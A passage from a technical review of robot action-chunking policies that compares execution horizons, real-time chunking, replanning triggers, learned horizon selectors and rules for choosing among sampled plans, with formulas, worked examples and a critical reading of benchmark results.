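| Wait per prediction (seconds) | 0.295 | 0.296 | 0.261 |
| Time until release (seconds) | 8.26 | 7.38 | 6.99 |
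| Time without the waits (seconds) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The last row is the total time minus the time spent waiting, which is the number of predictions multiplied by the wait for each one. The arm spent the same time moving at every horizon, so the whole difference in total time comes from waiting. With a horizon of ten actions, the arm would move for 0.5 seconds and then wait for about 0.3 seconds, so it would stand still for more than a third of the attempt.

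When nothing else is moving, these waits only make the task take longer. On a belt moving at 5 cm per second, a cube travels about 1.5 cm during each one. With a horizon of ten, synchronous policies succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts on the moving belt, while asynchronous methods succeeded in 12 to 15. Even with so few attempts, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

PUMA, one of the policies that Li and colleagues tested, uses several past images to estimate how objects are moving. It also failed at short horizons when it had to wait for each prediction, but it succeeded in 60 to 70% of attempts at every horizon tested when it ran asynchronously.

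Even with asynchronous execution, the robot has to pause if it runs out of actions before the next chunk arrives. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a real-robot setup in which this happened for most predictions. Measuring uncertainty can add to the computation time. In *ChunkTrust* (2026), an average simulated attempt with a version of AAC took 47.6 seconds, 21.0 of which went to computing predictions. Simulators usually freeze the scene while the policy computes, so the success rate doesn't reflect the delay.

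Li and colleagues also raised the action rate on the fast belt from 20 to 30 commands per second, and success rose for every method tested. ABPolicy, which plans a smooth curve instead of separate actions, went from 13% to 93%. FASTER, which sends the first actions of a chunk before computing the rest, went from 0% to 33%. There were 15 attempts per setting.

They explain that the robot finishes the same chunk sooner at the higher rate, so the cube has less time to move before the next observation. Nine actions, the horizon they used for ABPolicy, take 0.45 seconds at the lower rate, while the cube moves 2.25 cm, and 0.30 seconds at the higher rate, while it moves 1.5 cm. But the arm also moves 1.5 times as fast at the higher rate, which could help it catch the cube even without fresher images, and the test did not separate the two effects.

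### When chunks do not join

Asynchronous execution keeps the arm moving, but a chunk computed from an older image may not fit the motion already under way. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that passes over an obstacle and a new one that passes underneath. If the new chunk arrives seven steps late, switching to it requires an abrupt change of direction. Averaging the two chunks makes the motion gentler but may steer the arm into the obstacle.

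Even with synchronous execution, shorter horizons make motion less smooth. *REACT* measures jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In simulation, average jerk rose from 659 to 1,464 when the robot executed ten actions instead of 50 before replanning. The policy's training demonstrations averaged 570. Jerky movement can spill rice, loosen a grip or carry the robot into states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

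### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine designed real-time chunking to prevent both the waits and the jerks. It computes each new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one, and makes the two agree where they overlap. They compare this to inpainting, in which software fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

Suppose a policy predicts actions in chunks of 16, and each prediction takes four steps to compute. The robot will execute four more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the software fixes the first four actions of the new chunk to match them. The next seven overlap with the old chunk, but the policy can still change them. The last five extend past the old chunk, so the policy plans them from scratch.

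Each action *i*, counted from zero, gets a weight *W*<sub>i</sub> that determines how strongly the old chunk constrains it. The weight is 1 for the first *d* actions, where *d* is the delay, and 0 for the last *s*. For those in between, with a prediction horizon of *H*, it is

*W*<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub>(e<sup>c<sub>i</sub></sup> − 1)/(e − 1), where *c*<sub>i</sub> = (*H* − *s* − *i*)/(*H* − *s* − *d* + 1)

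In the example, the fifth action has a weight of 0.71, the eighth 0.19 and the eleventh 0.01. The new chunk therefore follows the old plan closely at first and can respond more to the new image in later actions.

The software applies these weights while the policy turns noise into actions. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk *m* from the current mixture *x* and compares it with the old chunk *y*. It then adds a correction to the network's direction *v*:

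*v*′ = *v* + *g* · (∂*m*/∂*x*)ᵀ *W*(*y* − *m*)

The difference *y* − *m* measures how far the new plan departs from the old one, and the derivative shows how to change *x* to reduce that difference. The factor *g* is the smaller of a fixed limit *β* and (*τ*² + (1 − *τ*)²)/(*τ*(1 − *τ*)). This expression is 2 halfway through the process, at *τ* = 0.5, but grows without bound near the start. Without the limit, the method became unstable with the few denoising steps that robots typically use.

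The method needs no retraining, but the correction takes time. In tests with π0.5, it lengthened a prediction from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

### Do smoother joins make short horizons safe?

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to the actions. Success kept rising as the execution horizon became shorter, which suggests that joining the chunks properly can remove much of the harm from frequent replanning. However, the policies learned from automated experts that had practised by trial and error, so they probably had few human pauses to copy. The results therefore provide little evidence about robots that stall.

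On six real tasks for two arms, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, a robot using real-time chunking completed more of the work per unit of time than one that executed 25 actions and then paused. It was faster even without counting the pauses, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds didn't reduce its performance. With the same delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so badly that a safety mechanism stopped them.

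A later version, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), avoids the extra computation by simulating delays during training. The network receives the first few demonstrated actions without noise and learns to predict only the rest. At run time, it receives the fixed actions from the old chunk in the same way. With π0.6, a newer model, the delay was 108 milliseconds instead of 135, and the two versions had similar success at building boxes and making espresso.

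The training-time version uses only the old plan's actions that are certain to be executed and leaves out the gradually weakening link to the rest of that plan. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds such a link to training.

Other groups' results are mixed. In Li and colleagues' conveyor tests, real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, although on the cylinder task it took about 0.33 seconds to deliver its first action and FASTER took about 0.1. A smooth join seems to have made up for the much slower computation. ABPolicy, which also fits each new curve to the arm's recent motion, did best. But Hammele and colleagues found no detectable difference when they switched off inpainting, in a test with 26 actions per chunk, where joins are less frequent than at short horizons.

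The training-time version did badly in *REACT*'s experiments. When it replanned after every ten actions, it succeeded in only 17.7% of attempts on the real arms, and its motion in simulation was jerkier than with ordinary replanning. One possible reason is that a prediction took only about two control steps, so only two of the 50 actions were fixed. That may join the chunks without preventing the policy from changing its plan immediately afterwards. It wouldn't explain the jerkier motion, which may point to a problem with how the network was trained for this test.

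REACT's own method revises a single plan with each new image instead of starting a new one. It divides the 50 actions into five blocks of ten, with the nearest block almost free of noise and the furthest still pure noise. Each new image guides one denoising step for all five blocks. The robot then executes the first block, the others move forward, and new noise fills the end. Five successive images therefore guide each action before the robot executes it. The basic version succeeded in 65.7% of attempts on the real arms, compared with 35.9% for the policy that replanned from scratch after every ten actions. The method requires retraining.

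### Is entropy the wrong trigger?

AAC chooses its execution horizon from the entropy of 20 sampled plans. Li and colleagues tested it on the conveyor using the checkpoint with more training. AAC did not beat the best fixed horizon on any belt setting, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts.

They give two reasons. Sampling 20 plans doubled the delay before the first new action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds, during which a cube on the fast belt moves about 1.4 cm. They also argue that entropy is the wrong trigger for replanning. Entropy rises in unfamiliar scenes and when several actions would work equally well, but they don't expect a new image to change the decision in either case. Entropy is low when the policy is confident, even if the cube is about to move out of reach.

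The argument is most convincing when two plans are equally good, because a robot that takes a new image before committing to either will usually face the same choice again. Ben-Ami and colleagues' method, DUAC, partly avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty within one plan. A new image could sometimes help in unfamiliar scenes, for instance if the gripper had briefly blocked the camera's view of the cube.

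Whether entropy rises when an object is moving depends on what the policy has learned. π0.5 receives only current images, so it can't see directly how fast the belt is moving. Its training included a stationary belt and two moving speeds. If a policy had learned all three conditions perfectly, its samples would spread apart over time because each speed puts the cube in a different place, and entropy would rise. If it had settled on one speed, entropy would stay low even as the robot missed the cube. Li and colleagues don't report entropy values from their attempts, so their experiment can't show which of these happened.

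The longer delay can't fully explain AAC's failures either, since a stationary cube doesn't move away while the computer is working. AAC may have cut chunks at bad moments, as the paper suggests, or the delay may have led to poor joins between them. The result is also specific to AAC's rule, which responds to a rise in entropy within a chunk and ignores the overall level of entropy. A measure that needs less computation, used with a different rule, might do better.

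The study's small samples limit what it can establish. Most of the comparisons on the real robot used 15 to 20 attempts per setting. The tests of AAC and the two checkpoints used 45, but even then the best fixed horizon's 66.7% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52 to 79%. People moved the cup and the can by hand, so no two methods faced the same motion. The researchers also adapted the competing methods to π0.5, sometimes leaving out parts of the original systems, so a poor result may reflect the adaptation.

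## Are there better reasons to replan than the policy's own uncertainty?

A policy's uncertainty can be low when its plan will miss the cup, or high when it has two plans that would both reach it. That is why the researchers who tested AAC on a conveyor belt consider entropy the wrong trigger for replanning. Some newer methods instead predict what the robot's actions will do and check whether the result is acceptable. Others learn from past successes and failures how long to follow a chunk before replanning. Almost all of these newer methods need an extra trained network, and several need a record of attempts and their outcomes.

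### When the world departs from the plan

*Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early check of this kind. A diffusion model can estimate how probable a plan is as well as produce one. The robot follows its plan while the estimated probability stays high and replans when it falls. For example, a plan that leads through a door becomes improbable if the door turns out to be shut. But the estimate comes from the planner itself, so a bad plan that resembles the training data can keep a high estimated probability.

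Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, use a separate network to predict what the cameras should see. π0.5 turns each image into a list of numbers, its visual features. The researchers train a network of about 40 million parameters on the demonstrations to predict how these features will change after a given action. While the robot carries out a chunk, the software compares the predicted change *p* with the observed change *r*:

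*E* = 1 − (*p* · *r*)/(‖*p*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The score is 0 if the features change in the predicted direction, 1 if they change at right angles to it, and 2 if they change in the opposite direction. The features should change differently when the gripper closes on air than when it lifts a cup.

The software interrupts the chunk when the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row. The threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their median distance from that median, so a single odd image has little effect. At ten actions per second, the five scores span about 0.4 seconds.

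As with DVAC, the threshold adapts to a persistent problem. After an interruption, the monitor cannot trigger again for ten steps, and by then a continuing mismatch may have raised the threshold enough to go undetected.

A new chunk may repeat the old mistake, since it comes from the same policy in nearly the same situation, so VLA-Corrector steers the first chunk after an interruption. Suppose there were only two features, with a predicted change of (3, 0) and an actual change of (2, 1). The difference, (1, −1), is the correction still needed. At each denoising step, VLA-Corrector adjusts the policy network's direction so that the predicted effect of the chunk's first action points more towards (1, −1).

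Pan and colleagues tested the trigger and the steering separately on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, with 2,500 attempts per method. In every case, the robot kept moving while π0.5 computed the next chunk.

| When the robot replanned | Success (%) | Predictions per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| About every 26 actions, with real-time chunking | 61.3 | 3.85 |
| After a mismatch | 62.4 | 4.08 |
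| After a mismatch, with a random push to the new chunk | 61.9 | 4.12 |
| After a mismatch, with the new chunk steered | 67.1 | 3.88 |

Replanning after a mismatch worked only slightly better than replanning on a fixed schedule. Nearly all of the gain came from using the mismatch to change the next plan.

Against a policy that executed all 50 actions, the trigger alone looked much more useful, raising success from 48.7% to 60.4%. But replanning every ten actions would have raised it to 64.5%, with four times as many predictions. The results for the complete method also vary a good deal. From the same 48.7% baseline, it reached 54.3%, 58.7% and 64.4% in different experiments in the paper.

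On RoboTwin, VLA-Corrector succeeded in 73.1% of 5,000 attempts, compared with 69.4% for a constant horizon of 30 actions, which needed more predictions. On a real arm, VLA-Corrector raised average success over nine tasks from 55.6% to 73.3%, with 20 attempts per task. The gain was largest, from 40.0% to 68.3%, on three tasks in which a person moved the object or the target during the attempt. The real-arm tests didn't include a shorter fixed horizon, which might also have helped with moved objects.

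*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) responds to a mismatch without running the policy again. It samples several chunks at the start, and a small world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions, estimates the state the robot should be in after each action in each chunk. At each step, the robot compares its actual state with these predictions and takes its next action from the chunk whose prediction is closest. If a push moves the arm to the left, the robot can switch to a chunk that was predicted to put the arm further left at that moment.

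In the robot tests, encoding an image and updating the predictions took less than 10 milliseconds, while running the VLA took more than 100. On one precise insertion task with outside disturbances, π0.5 succeeded 10% of the time with open-loop chunks and 65% with the method. The method can only use corrections that are already among the samples. In simulation, it worked better when the demonstrations included recoveries from errors.

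### Judging a plan before executing it

A monitor like VLA-Corrector's reacts only after something has gone wrong, and by then the cup may have tipped over. In *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to estimate in advance how likely it is that the policy can still complete the task after executing the first *h* actions of a chunk.

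Their verifier starts from the policy's internal summary of the images, the instruction and the robot's joints, which it compresses to 128 numbers. For a chunk of 50 actions, it predicts how this summary will look after every block of five. It then gives each block a score *q* between 0 and 1 for whether success is still possible after that block. The score for executing the first *k* blocks is

*S*<sub>k</sub> = (*q*<sub>1</sub> *q*<sub>2</sub> … *q*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>1/√k</sup>

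The robot executes blocks until the next one would bring this score, *S*, below 0.9. Suppose the first three blocks score 0.97, 0.97 and 0.85. *S* is 0.96 after two blocks and would be 0.88 after three, so the robot executes the ten actions in the first two blocks and replans. The exponent keeps long chunks from failing the test merely because their scores combine many numbers slightly below 1.

Unlike AAC's rule, this one responds to the overall level of the scores. The robot executes all 50 actions if every block scores 0.97, 20 if every block scores 0.95, and five if every block scores 0.90.

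The researchers run the policy with randomly chosen horizons and record only whether each attempt succeeds, so individual blocks are never labelled good or bad. After a success, training raises the scores of all the blocks. After a failure, it lowers the product of the scores, because at least one block must have been bad, and it also penalises the sum of 1 − *q*, where *q* is a block's score. If the product for ten blocks has to fall to 0.35, lowering all ten scores to 0.90 has a penalty of 1.0, while lowering one score to 0.35 and leaving the others at 1 has a penalty of only 0.65. Training therefore tends to give low scores to only a few blocks.

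A real Franka arm attempted three tasks, with 30 attempts per task and method.

| Success (%) by number of actions executed | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | Chosen by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a tray | 16.7 | 66.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 80.0 |
| Stack two cubes | 10.0 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Press a button | 23.3 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 76.7 |
| Average | 16.7 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 74.4 |
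| Predictions per attempt | 69.6 | 36.5 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 12.9 |

The verifier averaged 74.4%, compared with 41.1% for the strongest constant, and the robot made about a third as many predictions. Even picking the best constant for each task after seeing the results would have given 54.4%. A constant of 20 might have done better than the four tested, but it would have had to do much better to match the verifier.

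In simulation, the verifier does only slightly better than methods that use the policy's own signals. With the 50-action π0.5 on LIBERO, it succeeded 94.7% of the time, while AutoHorizon, which uses only attention weights, succeeded 94.5% of the time with slightly fewer predictions. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the verifier's success rate was 58.6%, compared with 55.8% for the best constant replanning interval. The real-arm tests included no other adaptive method, so it's unclear how much of the large gain there depends on predicting consequences.

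The choice of threshold is a bigger concern. Kim and colleagues varied the threshold while keeping the same trained verifier on LIBERO, where the best constant horizon reached 87.5%.

| Threshold | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 82.8 | 85.7 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Average number of actions executed | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.8 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 lengthened the average horizon by less than one action, but success fell by nine points, to below that of the best constant horizon. With 2,000 attempts per setting, chance can't explain such a drop. The figure for 0.90 comes from the main experiment, so a difference between the runs may have contributed. If not, the method is very sensitive to the exact threshold.

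This also makes it harder to tell which parts of the method matter. The verifier succeeded in 84.6% of attempts when it didn't predict the future summary, and in 87.0% when it used general-purpose image features instead of the policy's own. But the researchers also tested these versions at a threshold of 0.90, and each might have needed a different one.

A separate check does show that the predictions depend on the planned actions. The predicted summary had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one the robot later observed, but only 0.53 when the researchers gave the network actions from another attempt at the same task.

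### Do the predicted futures agree?

*Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a world model with the sampling used in AAC. The method, CA³C, samples three chunks and predicts the images that would follow from each. It calculates how much of the predicted change in the scene differs between the three futures. If this difference starts to grow faster at some point, the robot executes the actions up to that point. Otherwise, it executes as many as the method allows. In both cases, it follows the chunk whose predicted future is closest to the average of the three.

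Comparing outcomes should help when different motions lead to the same result. But the arm is visible in the predicted images, so two routes to the same grasp still count as disagreement along the way. Like AAC, CA³C does not use the overall level of disagreement, so if the three futures differ strongly from the start but diverge no faster later, the robot executes the longest chunk.

On 24 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, CA³C raised π0.5's success rate from 88.1% to 93.5%. Always executing eight actions before replanning, or always ten, gave 92.9%, so most of the gain came from executing more actions than the default of five. On a real robot, CA³C succeeded in 72 of 100 attempts, compared with 67 for the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

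Agreement doesn't imply success, because three chunks that all miss the cup can produce matching futures. Adaptive Action Acceptance, the method from *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* that groups similar sampled paths, also relies on agreement. In a second check, it fixes some actions in a chunk, has the policy generate the others again, and accepts only the part that comes out nearly the same. This check tests whether the policy is consistent with itself, not what its actions will do. Kim and colleagues ran Adaptive Action Acceptance on LIBERO with a policy that predicts ten actions, and it succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, compared with 97.5% for executing all ten every time.

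### Learning when to stop

In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to choose the horizon and reward it when the robot succeeds, rather than specifying what makes a chunk trustworthy. The VLA stays unchanged. The network receives the VLA's features for the images and instruction, the planned actions, and the direction of the last denoising step.

The network makes a series of choices between continuing and stopping. On the real robot, it can choose 30, 35, 40, 45 or 50 actions. It outputs four probabilities: *p*<sub>1</sub> for continuing from 30 to 35, *p*<sub>2</sub> for continuing from 35 to 40, and so on. To execute exactly the *k*th option, the robot must continue *k* − 1 times and then stop:

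*P*(*k*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> … *p*<sub>k−1</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>)

The longest option has no final stop, so the last factor drops out. The Bernoulli-Continuation Policy (BCP) is named after the Bernoulli trial, a choice between two outcomes with a fixed probability. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Actions executed | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
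| Probability of continuing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Probability of this horizon | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The low value at 40 makes the robot most likely to stop there. It also makes horizons of 45 and 50 less likely, because the robot would have to carry out the same doubtful actions to reach them. An ordinary classifier would have to learn separately that these longer horizons are risky.

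Nobody knows the right horizon for a given chunk, so the network learns by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a higher reward. From each starting situation, the robot makes seven attempts with horizons drawn from the network and one with the usual fixed horizon. A failed attempt earns 0. A successful one earns

*R* = 1 + 0.7 max(*η*, 0) + 0.3 min(*η*, 0), where *η* = tanh(ln(*C*<sub>fixed</sub>/*C*))

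Here *C* is the number of predictions in the attempt, and *C*<sub>fixed</sub> is the number in the fixed-horizon attempt. With half as many predictions, *η* is 0.6 and the reward is 1.42. With twice as many, *η* is −0.6 and the reward is 0.82. A success therefore always gets a higher reward than a failure, and the penalty for extra predictions is small if they are needed. Training then makes the horizons from attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

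Xu and colleagues tested these parts on a simulated task of hanging a mug on a rack. The original policy succeeded in 41% of attempts. An ordinary classifier trained on success alone raised this to 78%, the continue-or-stop network to 83%, and the full reward to 87%. The reward also reduced the average number of predictions from 13.8 to 10.2. Retraining the 443-million-parameter part of the VLA that generates actions gave a 79% success rate with a fixed horizon.

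On a real robot, BCP hung the mug in 84% of attempts, compared with 44% for full chunks of 50 actions and 48% for AAC. The handle had to be within 2 cm of the right position relative to the hook, and with BCP the robot replanned shortly before hanging the mug. BCP also raised success at picking up a slippery bottle from 74% to 92%. It never executed fewer than 30 actions in these tests, so very short chunks can't explain the gain, although fixed chunks of 30 or 40 actions might have produced some of it. In simulation, fixed chunks of 20, 30 and 40 actions fell far short of BCP's gain. Over all 50 RoboTwin tasks, BCP raised success from 89.9% to 93.9% with only 4% more predictions per attempt.

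BCP can also improve policies whose samples never differ, such as Action Chunking with Transformers. It raised that policy's success rate on 13 hard tasks from 16.1% to 21.5%.

The researchers believe that BCP works because it replans just before critical moments. To test whether timing matters, they kept the horizon at 50 but shortened the first chunk, which shifted all the later replanning points. Across 50 possible shifts, average success was 93.7% with the best shift for each task and 82.5% with the worst. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would separate the best and worst of 50 equally good shifts by about 11 points if each had 100 independent attempts, the number used for evaluation elsewhere in the paper. BCP's own results are better evidence that timing matters. Its network also takes the planned actions as input, so it could have learned something like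 PACE's rule of stopping where the motion slows down, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

### Replanning at every step where it helps

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) also learns the horizon from success, but its network can choose any number of actions from one to the whole chunk. The network is an ordinary classifier, the kind that did worse than continue-or-stop choices on the mug. A success after *t* actions gets a reward of *γ*<sup>t</sup>, where *γ* is slightly below 1, regardless of how many predictions the robot made. The reward therefore favours finishing in fewer actions but doesn't discourage frequent replanning.

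The gains in simulation are large. Success at attaching a table leg rose from 70.3% with the best constant horizon to 95.2%. For a round table, it rose from 29.9% to 93.8%, although it reached only 53.0% when the parts started in more varied positions. Success at inserting a syringe into a needle in mid-air rose from 10.2% to 29.0%. In a task with three pegs, the network often chose a horizon close to one while the robot inserted the tightest peg, and long horizons while it moved through free space.

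The robot didn't stall at such short horizons, perhaps because its policies learned from an automated demonstrator instead of people. They also received the exact positions of all objects instead of images. The network sees each chunk before choosing how much of it to execute, so it could learn to reject a poor chunk by executing one action and then drawing a new chunk. In that case, the method would partly be choosing among plans.

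One comparison in the paper gives the learned horizon an advantage, because the baseline in the peg task always executed six actions before replanning, even at the highest level of added noise, where the researchers had found that two worked better. At that level, the learned horizon succeeded in 61.4% of attempts and the baseline in 37.7%, but part of that gap comes from the poor choice of six actions for the baseline.

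### What the extra networks need to know

The methods that predict consequences or learn from success need additional data, unlike AAC and AutoHorizon. These data often come from the same tasks used to test the methods.

| Method | What the extra network learns from |
|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector | The demonstrations for each test suite |
| Predictive verification | 6,000 attempts on LIBERO, or 50 per real task, labelled as successes or failures |
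| CA³C | Recorded actions and images for each test suite |
| BCP | Repeated attempts in simulation, or 128 on the real robot |

In simulation, BCP trained on about 300,000 attempts, over 300 steps that each had four rounds of attempts in 256 parallel simulations. The real-robot figures are far more practical, but each attempt still needs a reset and a way to judge whether it succeeded. AAC had no such practice on the mug task, so comparing its 48% with BCP's 84% isn't a fair test of the two signals.

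A prediction network's predictions can be wrong in an unfamiliar setting even when the robot is doing well. When Pan and colleagues used a network trained on LIBERO to monitor MetaWorld tasks, success rose by 3 points, compared with 10 for a network trained on MetaWorld. Predictive verification has a further risk because it uses the policy's own features to evaluate the future. If those features don't capture a transparent cup, the verifier may approve a grasp that misses it. The LIBERO tests of predictive verification used new starting positions but no new tasks.

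BCP still helps when familiar tasks look different. After training on tidy RoboTwin scenes, it gained about four points on average in both tidy and randomised scenes. On the mug task, its gain fell from 46 points in tidy scenes to 26 in randomised ones. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, a version trained on ordinary LIBERO succeeded in 37.7% of attempts, about three points more than AAC and seven more than the fixed horizon. These tests don't show whether the network would choose sensible horizons for a task it had never practised.

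Even a correct judgement may leave the robot with no better action to take. If the verifier scores every option below its threshold, the robot still executes the shortest one, which is five actions long, and then gets another chunk from the same policy. BCP has the same limit. Xu and colleagues note that when the planned actions are fundamentally wrong, replanning at a better moment may not correct them.

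## How should a robot choose among several sampled plans?

A policy that samples its plans can give the robot several ways to pick up a cup, and the control software can choose which one to follow. The software needs a rule for choosing, because a plan drawn at random from 16 samples is on average no better than a single sample. In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on LIBERO, where a policy succeeded in 91.9% of rollouts with one sample and 91.6% with a random choice among 16.

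Researchers have tried rules that favour the plan closest to the previous one, the plan most like the other samples, the plan that scores best under the model's own probabilities, and the plan most like past successes.

### Staying close to the previous plan

Liu and colleagues proposed Bidirectional Decoding in 2024 to resolve the conflict between consistency and reactivity that their inequality describes. The robot replans after every action, so it always has a recent image, and the selection rule keeps it from switching between plans.

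At every step, the software draws 16 chunks from the policy and 16 from a weaker version of it, saved early in training. It first measures how far each chunk departs from the one it chose a step earlier, over the future steps that both cover:

*L*<sub>B</sub> = Σ<sub>τ</sub> *ρ*<sup>τ</sup> ‖*a*<sub>τ</sub> − *â*<sub>τ</sub>‖

Here *a*<sub>τ</sub> is the new chunk's action at future step *τ*, *â*<sub>τ</sub> is the old chunk's action for the same step, and *ρ* is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. This score measures backward coherence.

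The second score, forward contrast, is a chunk's average distance from other samples of the trained policy minus its average distance from samples of the weaker, half-trained policy. It is low for a chunk that resembles the trained policy's output and differs from the weaker policy's mistakes. To avoid comparing plans that take different routes, the software uses only the three samples from each policy closest to the previous plan. It then adds the two scores and executes the first action of the chunk with the lowest total.

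Suppose the previous plan goes left around an obstacle, with the gripper 1, 2 and 3 cm left of centre at the next three steps. Suppose also that *ρ* is ½ and the software keeps two reference samples from each policy instead of three. The weaker policy's first sample puts the gripper 1, 1 and 4 cm left of centre at those steps, and its second puts it 0, 2 and 4 cm left.

| Candidate | Distance left of centre (cm) | Backward coherence | Forward contrast | Total |
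|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 0.25 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1, −2, −3 | 5.5 | 13.5 − 12 = 1.5 | 7 |

Candidate A is closest to the previous plan, but it also resembles the weaker policy's output, so the robot follows candidate B. It rejects candidate C, which goes around the other side.

That result is good if the obstacle is still there, but bad if the cup has just moved to the right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following an outdated plan can perpetuate a mistake, and they intend forward contrast to correct this. However, forward contrast uses the samples nearest to the previous plan as its reference. If 13 of the 16 samples lead to the cup's new position and three still lead to the old one, those three become the reference. The other 13 are far from both reference sets, and the two distances nearly cancel, as they do for candidate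 C. Backward coherence then determines the choice, and the robot may well keep going to the old position until no sample leads there.

On seven simulated tasks, with 300 rollouts each, Bidirectional Decoding raised success by a relative 32% over a single random sample. Both methods replanned after every action, which can itself lower success. When a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block, replanning after every action with random samples did worse than open-loop execution. Bidirectional Decoding recovered only about a third of that loss, succeeding in 54.4% of rollouts. With moderate noise added to the actions, it succeeded in 45.3%, seven percentage points more than random samples and far more than open-loop execution.

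In the real-world tests, one arm placed an object in a cup that a person was moving, and another picked up a cup that someone was pulling with a string. Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at the second task about twice as often as any other method, in 20 attempts per method.

### Steering the plan instead of sorting samples

If a policy has learned ten equally likely ways of doing a task, a single sampled plan has a 10% chance of using the same way as the previous plan. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one does is 81%. Bidirectional Decoding therefore needs more samples when the policy's plans are more varied.

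*Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (Malhotra, Liu and Finn, 2025) avoids this by pulling the chunk towards the previous plan while the policy is still turning noise into actions. At each denoising step, the software calculates the squared distance between the two plans, giving each later action half the weight of the one before, and moves the new chunk slightly to reduce this distance. A guidance weight *β* determines how far the chunk moves. With *β* = 0.1, each denoising step would close 20% of the gap for the first overlapping action, 10% for the second and 5% for the third. Real-time chunking uses a similar correction to join chunks smoothly.

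Guidance reduces the number of samples a robot needs. On the T-shaped block, Malhotra and colleagues got close to their best result with a single guided sample, while choosing the most coherent of several unguided samples took up to 16. The advantage of guidance grew when the target moved, from 9% with a stationary target to 26.5% at the highest speed. On a task of fitting a nut over a peg, the advantage also grew with the variety of the demonstrations, from 6.4% with the least varied to 14.3% with the most varied.

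These comparisons again use a robot that replans after every action. With 16 actions per chunk, guided and unguided sampling performed about equally well on the moving target. Guidance also improved GR00T N1 by 28.4% on a set of RoboCasa tasks, but executing more actions before replanning might have produced much of the same gain. Liang and colleagues found that the later GR00T N1.5 did much better on RoboCasa when it executed eight actions at a time instead of two.

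The guidance weight needs tuning for each task, and Malhotra and colleagues suggest that software should eventually adjust it during the attempt. A high weight suits a task where the old plan is still valid. After a surprise, it has the same drawback as backward coherence, and with only one sample the robot has no alternative plan.

### Picking the most typical plan

A diffusion policy occasionally produces an odd plan, either because of an unlucky draw of noise or because it learned from a bad demonstration. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) filters out such plans by sampling 100 plans and executing one from the region where the samples are most concentrated.

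KDPE compares only the eighth action of each plan, the last one that the robot will execute before replanning. It scores the similarity of two such actions as

*k* = exp[−½(*d*²/*σ*<sub>p</sub>² + *θ*²/*σ*<sub>r</sub>² + *g*²/*σ*<sub>g</sub>²)]

Here *d* is the distance between the two gripper positions, *θ* the angle between their orientations and *g* the difference in how far the gripper is open. The three bandwidths *σ* determine how quickly similarity falls as these differences grow. A plan's density is its average similarity to all the samples, up to a constant factor, and the robot follows the plan with the highest density.

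For example, suppose ten plans differ only in position. Six end at the same point, three end 20 cm away and one ends 20 cm further on. With a bandwidth of 5 cm, plans 20 cm apart have a similarity of only 0.0003, so the densities are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1 and the robot follows one of the six. If those six reach the cup, KDPE avoids the 40% chance of following another plan that comes with choosing at random. But if the six close the gripper just short of the cup and the three would have grasped it, KDPE rules out the only plans that would have succeeded.

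KDPE in effect chooses a plan by majority vote among the samples. Suppose the plans form two equally compact groups, one good and one bad, and each sample has a 60% chance of being good. In a draw of 100 samples, good plans will outnumber bad ones about 97% of the time, so KDPE raises the chance of choosing a good plan from 60% to about 97%. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being good, KDPE lowers the chance of choosing a good plan to about 2%. CA³C, which follows the plan whose predicted future is closest to the average of three, has a similar bias toward the majority.

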